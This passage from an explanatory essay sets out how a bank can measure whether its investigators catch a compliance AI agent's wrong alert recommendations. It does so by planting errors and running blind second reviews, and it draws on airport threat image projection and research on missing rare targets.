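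The study has limits as a guide to alert review. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a wrong score isn't the same as a wrong decision about a family. The workers heard the call and could open the county's records, so they may have decided from those without noticing that the scores were wrong. That independence is still useful, but an investigator who sees only the agent's summary doesn't have it. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

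A bank can copy this study whenever it discovers a fault in its agent. Suppose a data feed drops customers' expected takings for two weeks, and rerunning the agent with the correct data changes its recommendation on 80 of 900 alerts. If investigators overrode 8% of the original recommendations on those 80 alerts and 8% on the other 820, they were no more likely to reject a faulty recommendation than a sound one. The bank should rerun the agent several times on both versions of the data, because some recommendations may change by chance.

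### How airports plant threats

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so airports can't wait for a fault to test them. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, calls the added picture a fictional threat image. The machine can instead display a stored X-ray of an entire bag with a threat inside.

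Under the regulation, nothing may warn the screener that a test image is coming. After she responds or fails to respond, the system shows a message that the threat was a test. It also shows a message if she raises the alarm when no test image was projected, so it records false alarms as well as misses. Each screener logs in under her own identifier, and the system must be able to store her results for at least 12 months.

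A screener's hit rate is the share of test images she detects, the equivalent of a catch rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to the job.

But the 88% hit rate on test images may not hold for real threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from their own airport. After correcting for the sample's high share of images that screeners had missed, 34% of the test images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some threats appeared to pass through another object in the bag. Screeners had also complained about guns lying on top of a small purse, an implausible place for a terrorist to hide one. If screeners recognise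 test images by their odd appearance, their hit rate overstates how well they find real weapons.

### People miss more when errors are rare

Even a realistic test can overstate the catch rate in ordinary work, because people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007 Wolfe and others repeated the test with X-ray images of luggage. People missed 20% of the threats when half of the images contained one, and 46% when only 2% did.

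The effect also depends on how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game in which players screened luggage. They spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that professionals also miss rare targets. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they detected more threats in that set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

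*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after every decision whether they were right, probably because they were repeatedly told they were right to find nothing. Bank investigators rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory studies. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

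*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of these misses to hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. A bank could give investigators a few minutes to reverse a sign-off, and count their final answer.

All of these experiments involved looking at pictures, and reading a case file is a different task. But if investigators also become less suspicious when errors are rare, a better agent will lower their catch rate. Consider the investigator from the incentives example, who has an ability score of 2 and overrides only when she thinks the agent is more likely wrong than right. If she knows how often the agent is wrong and adjusts to it, signal detection theory predicts these results:

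| Wrong recommendations in her queue | Share of them she catches |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 2.2% | 18% |
| 7% | 38% |

### Why planting errors changes the result

Suppose this investigator's agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, and the bank plants enough errors to bring the total to 7%. She catches 38% of the planted errors, and the bank reports that as her catch rate. Once the test ends and she readjusts to the lower error rate, she catches 17%. If the bank planted only about one error in every 500 recommendations, the total would be 2.2% and the measured catch rate would be close to her usual 17%.

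Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this effect on students searching for the letters T and O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the students found 68.7% of the targets in an ordinary block of trials, where 20% of the displays contained a target. When the researchers raised that share to 40% by mixing in extra displays that all contained a target, the students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays.

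The benefit didn't depend on telling students which displays were tests, so a bank can't avoid the problem by keeping its planted errors secret. When all the added targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A bank that plants only structuring cases may therefore make its investigators better at spotting structuring and learn little about how they handle sanctions evasion.

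Higher vigilance is welcome if the bank wants to catch more errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. The bursts also increased false alarms, which for investigators would mean more overrides of correct recommendations.

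Experiments on people reviewing AI advice can have the same problem. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was wrong far more often than a bank would accept. Participants caught 39% of its errors, and they might have caught a smaller share if errors had been rarer.

Overestimating the catch rate also makes the agent look more accurate than it is. If the agent is wrong on 2% of alerts and investigators override 40% of its errors and 0.5% of its correct recommendations, the override rate is 1.29%. A bank that believed its investigators caught 80% of errors would use the formula to calculate an agent error rate of about 1%, half the true value.

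### Planting wrong recommendations in an alert queue

The bank can start with copies of alerts it has already decided, changing the names and account numbers. To create a wrong closure, it could take an old structuring case that clearly deserved a report and attach a recommendation to dismiss it because the deposits match expected takings. To create a wrong escalation, it could take an alert about a shop whose cash deposits came from the documented sale of a van and attach a recommendation to escalate. The agent's real mistakes are the best material because they come with the kind of rationale that investigators have to resist.

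The queue should also include copies with correct recommendations. Otherwise, anyone who recognises a copy knows that its recommendation is wrong. The correct copies also reveal which investigators override too often.

If the investigators catch all 60 of the wrong closures that the bank plants, the bank can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that they catch at least about 95% of errors like these. If they miss one, that lower limit falls to about 92%. If they catch 48, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, and the lower limit is about 70%.

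This result applies only to the team as a whole and to wrong closures. The bank needs another 60 cases to learn as much about wrong escalations. It also has to spread the cases out. If its investigators review 360 recommendations a month, planting all 60 wrong closures in one month would make them one in seven of the recommendations reviewed. Spread over a year, they would make up only 1.4%. If the agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, that still raises the share of wrong recommendations to about 3.3%, so the measured catch rate may be somewhat too high.

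For a random sample of alerts, including some of the planted ones, investigators can record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. If an investigator first chose to escalate an alert but then accepts a planted recommendation to close it, she deferred to the agent. If she had already chosen to close it, she missed or misjudged the evidence, and encouraging her to trust her own judgment won't help. The bank should calculate a separate catch rate for this sample, because recording a view first may make investigators more willing to defend it.

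### Blind second reviews of agreements and overrides

Planted errors show how investigators respond to mistakes the bank has anticipated. To find others, the bank needs different investigators to decide a random sample of real alerts without seeing the recommendation or the original decision.

The sample has to include agreements. If the bank audits only overrides, it can find every correct recommendation that an investigator wrongly changed, but no wrong recommendation that she accepted. In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts with 200 wrong recommendations, auditing 500 agreements would distinguish the careful investigators from those who barely read:

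| | Careful | Barely reads |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 9,791 | 9,990 |
| Wrong agreements in the whole queue | 40 | 190 |
| Wrong agreements expected in a sample of 500 | 2 | About 10 |
| Overrides | 209 | 10 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 160 | 10 |

The bank can also use the audit to estimate the share of real errors that investigators catch. For the careful investigators, each agreement in the sample stands for about 20 in the queue, so 2 wrong agreements suggest about 40 overall. If second reviews of all 209 overrides show that 160 were right, the investigators caught 160 of about 200 errors, or 80%. This estimate is rough because 2 wrong agreements in a sample of 500 are compatible with anything from about 5 to 140 in the whole queue, which puts the catch rate between 53% and 97%.

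The second reviewers shouldn't know which alerts were overrides. If the bank gave them only overrides, they could guess that someone had disagreed with the agent. They should get a mixture of overrides and other alerts, and see the original evidence, not just the agent's selection from it.

If the catch rate on planted errors is 90% but the rate estimated from second reviews is 40%, the planted errors are probably too easy, too frequent or too recognisable. The bank should then rely on the second reviews, even though they are less precise.

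### What the tests cost

Suppose a planted error takes an hour to prepare and half an hour to review. Sixty planted errors would take 90 hours. If the agent is wrong on 2% of alerts, the bank would have to review about 3,000 alerts to find 60 real errors through blind second reviews alone. At half an hour each, that would take 1,500 hours.

At half an hour each, auditing 500 agreements and 209 overrides would take about 355 hours. If investigators spend 90 seconds on each of the 10,000 alerts, the original review took only 250 hours, so checking 7% of the decisions would take longer than making all of them did. But if a proper look at an alert takes half an hour, the 90-second reviews are a more obvious problem than the length of the audit.

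Planted errors are more useful for measurement than for catching more errors. A bank that mainly wants to catch more errors could use the time for second reviews before decisions become final. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its subtitle that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

### Realism and staff trust

A test case can look fake for reasons unrelated to the crime. The customer may be missing from another of the bank's systems, or the account history may stop abruptly. Airports face the same problem when they display a stored X-ray of an entire bag, because a screener who saw the real bag would notice the mismatch. The regulation therefore requires them to keep the real bags out of her sight. It also requires an image library large enough that she is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. A bank would need matching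 test records in every system an investigator might open.

One way to check whether planted alerts look real is to ask investigators, after a test period, to guess which of 40 alerts were planted. If half were planted and the investigators classify about 20 correctly, they are doing no better than chance. If they classify 35 correctly, the catch rate probably reflects how easy the test cases were to recognize more than how well the investigators review alerts.

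Staff may see planted errors as traps, which would be reasonable if the bank used the results to discipline individuals. Each investigator usually sees too few planted errors to justify that. If 60 are divided among nine investigators, each sees six or seven, and someone who catches four of six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 22% to 96%. Investigators worried about discipline might also start escalating everything that could be a test, which would raise their scores but send innocent customers to the case team.

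Airports do use individual results, but their screeners see far more test images. Not all screeners resent the tests, and Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said the system made their work more engaging. A bank could tell staff that tests are running, show each person the right answer afterwards and report only team results to managers.

### Keeping test cases out of real filings

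A planted error can cause real harm if an investigator's response to it has effects outside the test. She might freeze an account, phone a branch or escalate the case to a team that files a SAR about a customer who doesn't exist. The software should therefore tell her that the alert was a test as soon as she signs, and stop the case from going further. It must also block any action outside the bank that she could take before signing.

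Working on copies protects real customers. If the bank attached a wrong recommendation to a live alert and the investigator accepted it, the test would close a case that needed a report. One person outside the investigations team could keep the list of test cases, much as the airport regulation requires an administrator for each projection system. The software should check the case number against that list before every filing. The bank should also exclude test cases from the agent's training data and from its ordinary override rate. In a month with 360 real recommendations and 30 overrides, counting 10 planted errors that investigators caught would raise the rate from 8.3% to 10.8%.

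### When the experts disagree

An X-ray either contains a planted gun or it doesn't, but experienced investigators can disagree about whether a customer's deposits are suspicious. Before planting an alert, the bank could have three experts judge it independently and use it only if all three agree. If they agree on 70 of 100 candidates, the bank has 70 usable cases, but these are the clearest ones, so the catch rate will overstate how well investigators do on the other 30. For those, the bank can report how often people disagree with the agent, without claiming to know who was right.

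Disagreement causes more trouble in second reviews, where real misses are rare. If the second reviewers wrongly reject 3% of correct decisions, they will report about 15 false misses in a sample of 500 agreements. The careful investigators' sample contained 2 real ones. A bank that counted every disagreement as an error would estimate that these investigators had missed about 330 errors in the whole queue, when they had missed 40.

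A third investigator should therefore decide each disputed alert, again without seeing the earlier decisions. If her mistakes were independent of the second reviewer's, she would repeat fewer than one of the 15. But the same ambiguous evidence is likely to mislead both, so some false misses will remain. The bank can estimate how many by also sending her some alerts on which the first two investigators and the agent all agreed, and counting how often she disagrees.
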